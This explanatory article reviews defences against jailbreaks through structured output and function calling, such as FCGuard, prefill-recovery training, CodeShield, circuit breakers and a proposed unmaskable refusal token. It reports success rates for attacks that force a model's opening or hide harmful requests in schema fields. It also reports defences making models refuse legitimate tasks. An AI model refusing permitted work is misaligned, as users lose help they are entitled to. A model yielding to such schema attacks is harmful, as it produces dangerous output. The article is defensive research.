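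The improvement could come from directing the model to the function definitions and history, or from the list of disguises, which describes the attack rather closely. If it comes mostly from the list, a new disguise might work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested FCGuard against attackers who adapt to it.

They measured the loss of usefulness in GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on 258 simple function-calling tasks and 176 legitimate tasks that look sensitive. The score for the simple tasks is the share of correct calls.

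| Model and tasks | Score, without → with FCGuard | Refusals, without → with FCGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple | 61.2% → 60.5% | 0% → 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, sensitive-looking | 78.0% → 72.2% | 0% → 7.4% |
| GPT-5.4, simple | 70.9% → 66.7% | 0% → 5.4% |
| GPT-5.4, sensitive-looking | 74.0% → 64.2% | 10.2% → 22.7% |

FCGuard is a poor trade-off on GPT-4o, where it made the model refuse 13 of the 176 sensitive-looking tasks and still let 84% of the attacks through. On GPT-5.4, it stopped the attacks but more than doubled the refusals of sensitive-looking tasks, from 18 to 40. The 14 refusals of simple tasks, about one in 18, may worry a deployer more, because most applications handle far more simple requests than sensitive ones. Liu and colleagues didn't measure these refusals on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini-3-Flash, the other two models on which the defence worked well.

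### Who can delete the instruction

How much a safety instruction helps depends on who assembles the request. In a finished application, the deployer's server adds the instruction to every request, so the end user can try to persuade the model to ignore it but can't delete it.

A provider can't rely on the client to end a function description with a reminder to refuse. In the attacks that Wu and Liu describe, the attacker writes that description to extract harmful text and will leave the reminder out.

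The provider could add the warning on its own servers, after the client's text, so that the client could not remove it. But the client would still control most of the surrounding text and could use it to weaken the warning. Every customer would also have more requests refused, including those whose applications are in no danger of misuse. It makes more sense for a provider to train the model to behave this way without the warning.

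### Training a model to refuse late

Qi and colleagues found that models are vulnerable to prefills because safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. To correct this, they built examples called safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and then a refusal *r*. The text reads strangely because the refusal starts mid-sentence.

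They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further by minimising

α × E[−log P(*r* | *x*, *h*_{≤*k*})] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(*y*′ | *x*′)],

where E is an average over the training examples. The first term rewards the model for refusing after *k* harmful tokens. In half of the cases *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise they drew it at random from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless questions *x*′ with the original model's own answers *y*′, so that the model doesn't start refusing everything. They set α to 0.2 and needed only 256 recovery examples.

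| Attack | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix on the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix on the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

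The training made the model much more resistant to prefills with little loss in answer quality. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the training. The prefills in the test were all shorter than the longest ones in training, so the results don't show how the model handles a harmful opening of several hundred tokens. The training also didn't protect the model against fine-tuning on harmful examples.

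The staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also deepens refusals. But a model trained on recovery examples might not write a refusal even where a schema leaves room for one, because the examples are prose. Wu and colleagues recommend extending the training to function-call arguments, but warn that this requires new examples and might make function calls less accurate.

CodeShield, the method that Zhang, Lu and Li developed for code, shows why more refusals in the training data may not be enough. Suppose, to simplify, that a model chooses between whole replies, with these invented probabilities:

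| Training | Refusal in prose | Harmless code | Harmful code | Harmful code when the grammar rules out prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 80% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% |
| CodeShield | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 10% |

Ordinary training makes the model look much safer in chat, where it cuts the rate of harmful code from 40% to 4%. But the model is still four times as likely to write harmful code as harmless code, so it will usually write harmful code once a grammar prevents it from refusing. CodeShield changes these odds directly by training the model to prefer harmless code to harmful code.

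Zhang, Lu and Li considered simpler safe replies, such as a refusal in a code comment, but rejected them because a client can write a grammar that doesn't allow comments. They instead drew varied harmless programs from a large public collection, so that a client would have to ban much of the programming language to exclude them all.

### Circuit breakers

With circuit breakers, a model is trained to divert its own processing when its internal activations resemble those that accompany harmful output, at any point in the reply. In principle, this defence is well suited to stopping attacks that force the opening of a reply, because it doesn't depend on how the reply began.

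Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a public version of the model with circuit breakers, using 50 AdvBench requests. They ran both models on their own machines and enforced a schema when the attack needed one.

| Attack | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based jailbreak | 82% | 6% |
| Harmful request in fixed-value fields | 84% | 32% |
| Request split between prompt and schema | 24% | 14% |
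| Prompt-based jailbreak and fixed-value fields together | 94% | 78% |

The defence stopped most of the schema attacks. The split request is a poor test, because it rarely worked on this small model anyway.

The combined attack is the most worrying result. If the prompt and the schema worked independently, the attack would succeed about 36% of the time (1 − 0.94 × 0.68). The actual rate was more than double that, so each part must have helped the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompt's framing kept the internal signs of harm from forming, so nothing triggered the circuit breakers, and that the schema then committed the model to an answer. They didn't examine the activations to confirm this.

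They also tested whether circuit breakers made the model worse at ordinary structured output, using 50 real schemas at each of four levels of difficulty. The figures are the share of replies that matched the schema.

| Difficulty | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 84% | 84% |
| Easy | 76% | 74% |
| Medium | 84% | 84% |
| Hard | 48% | 54% |

Zhang and colleagues write that the two models stayed within two percentage points of each other, but on the hardest schemas the gap is six points. That gap favours the model with circuit breakers and amounts to only three schemas, so it is probably due to chance. The error doesn't undermine their conclusion that they found no loss. However, the test is weak because the decoder enforced the schema for both models, so many of the failures may have come from unsupported schemas or unfinished replies. A reply can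 also fit a schema and still contain the wrong date. To find out whether circuit breakers harm ordinary use, somebody would have to check the contents of the fields.

### A refusal token that no schema can mask

The remaining option is to change the decoder. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping certain refusal tokens available even if the client's schema doesn't permit them. They describe the idea in only a sentence or two, so the details below are one way it could work.

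Suppose the provider adds a special token *r* to the vocabulary that means "I decline". The decoder masks everything outside the allowed set A(*y*) as usual but exempts *r*. The probability that the model declines at a given point is then

P′(*r* | *y*) = P(*r* | *y*) / [P(*r* | *y*) + Σ_{*w* ∈ A(*y*)} P(*w* | *y*)].

If the schema requires an opening brace but the decoder exempts a refusal token from this rule, a model that gives the brace a probability of 0.01 and the refusal token 0.90 will decline with probability 0.90 / 0.91, or about 99%. Without the exemption, it would have to write the brace.

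The model has to learn to use the token, because a newly added token would have a probability close to zero and the exemption would change nothing. Training would also have to cover the middle of a reply, as Qi and colleagues' method does, because the reply may begin with the client's fixed text.

Renormalisation can also cause mistaken refusals. For example, the calendar's `status` field permits only the value "confirmed". If the model gives that value a probability of 0.001 and the refusal token a stray 0.0001, renormalising produces a 9% chance of declining a harmless booking. The decoder could avoid this by checking the refusal token's probability before masking and allowing a refusal only if it is above a threshold such as 0.5. Without a threshold, small errors would also add up. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistaken refusal at each token gives about a 1% chance over a reply of 1,000 tokens.

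The software around the model would need several changes:

- After the refusal token, the parser has to abandon the schema and allow ordinary text, then let the reply end.
- Some decoders insert fixed text without running the model. They would have to stop and check for a refusal after each insertion.
- The API has to return the refusal separately and mark any JSON it has already streamed as void.
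- Clients must not be able to ban the token through the schema or through settings that lower a token's probability.

Decoding software already has a similar problem with tool calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can't produce the markers that open a tool call while a JSON schema is active, because they lie outside the grammar. An agent that has to reply in a fixed format may therefore be unable to use its tools. A decoder that could leave the schema for a tool call and then return to it would also have much of the mechanism needed to let the model refuse.

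Zhang and colleagues also suggest letting the model label its own output as unsafe with a marker that stays outside the JSON. The server would act on the marker while the client's schema stayed intact. They would combine this with a record of which tokens the schema forced and which the model chose, so that a filter could distinguish a harmful passage that the client supplied from one that the model wrote.

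*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a related method that doesn't depend on the model producing a marker. Partway through a reply, the software inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn and reads the model's activations at those tokens. These activations separated harmful from harmless replies much more clearly than those at the last word of the reply, and the separation improved as the reply got longer. A server could run this check on a copy of the unfinished reply, so the inserted tokens would never have to pass the client's schema. Each check would need extra computation.

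Zhang and colleagues didn't build or test the unmaskable refusal token, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The refusal field in OpenAI's API produces the same result for the client, but OpenAI's decoder isn't public. Zhang and colleagues reported their attacks to OpenAI and Google in early 2025 and can't tell what either company changed. They also notified the maintainers of XGrammar, an open-source grammar engine, who acknowledged the vulnerability. A fix in XGrammar would reach many companies that serve open models to customers, but people who run a model on their own computers could remove the exemption from the code.
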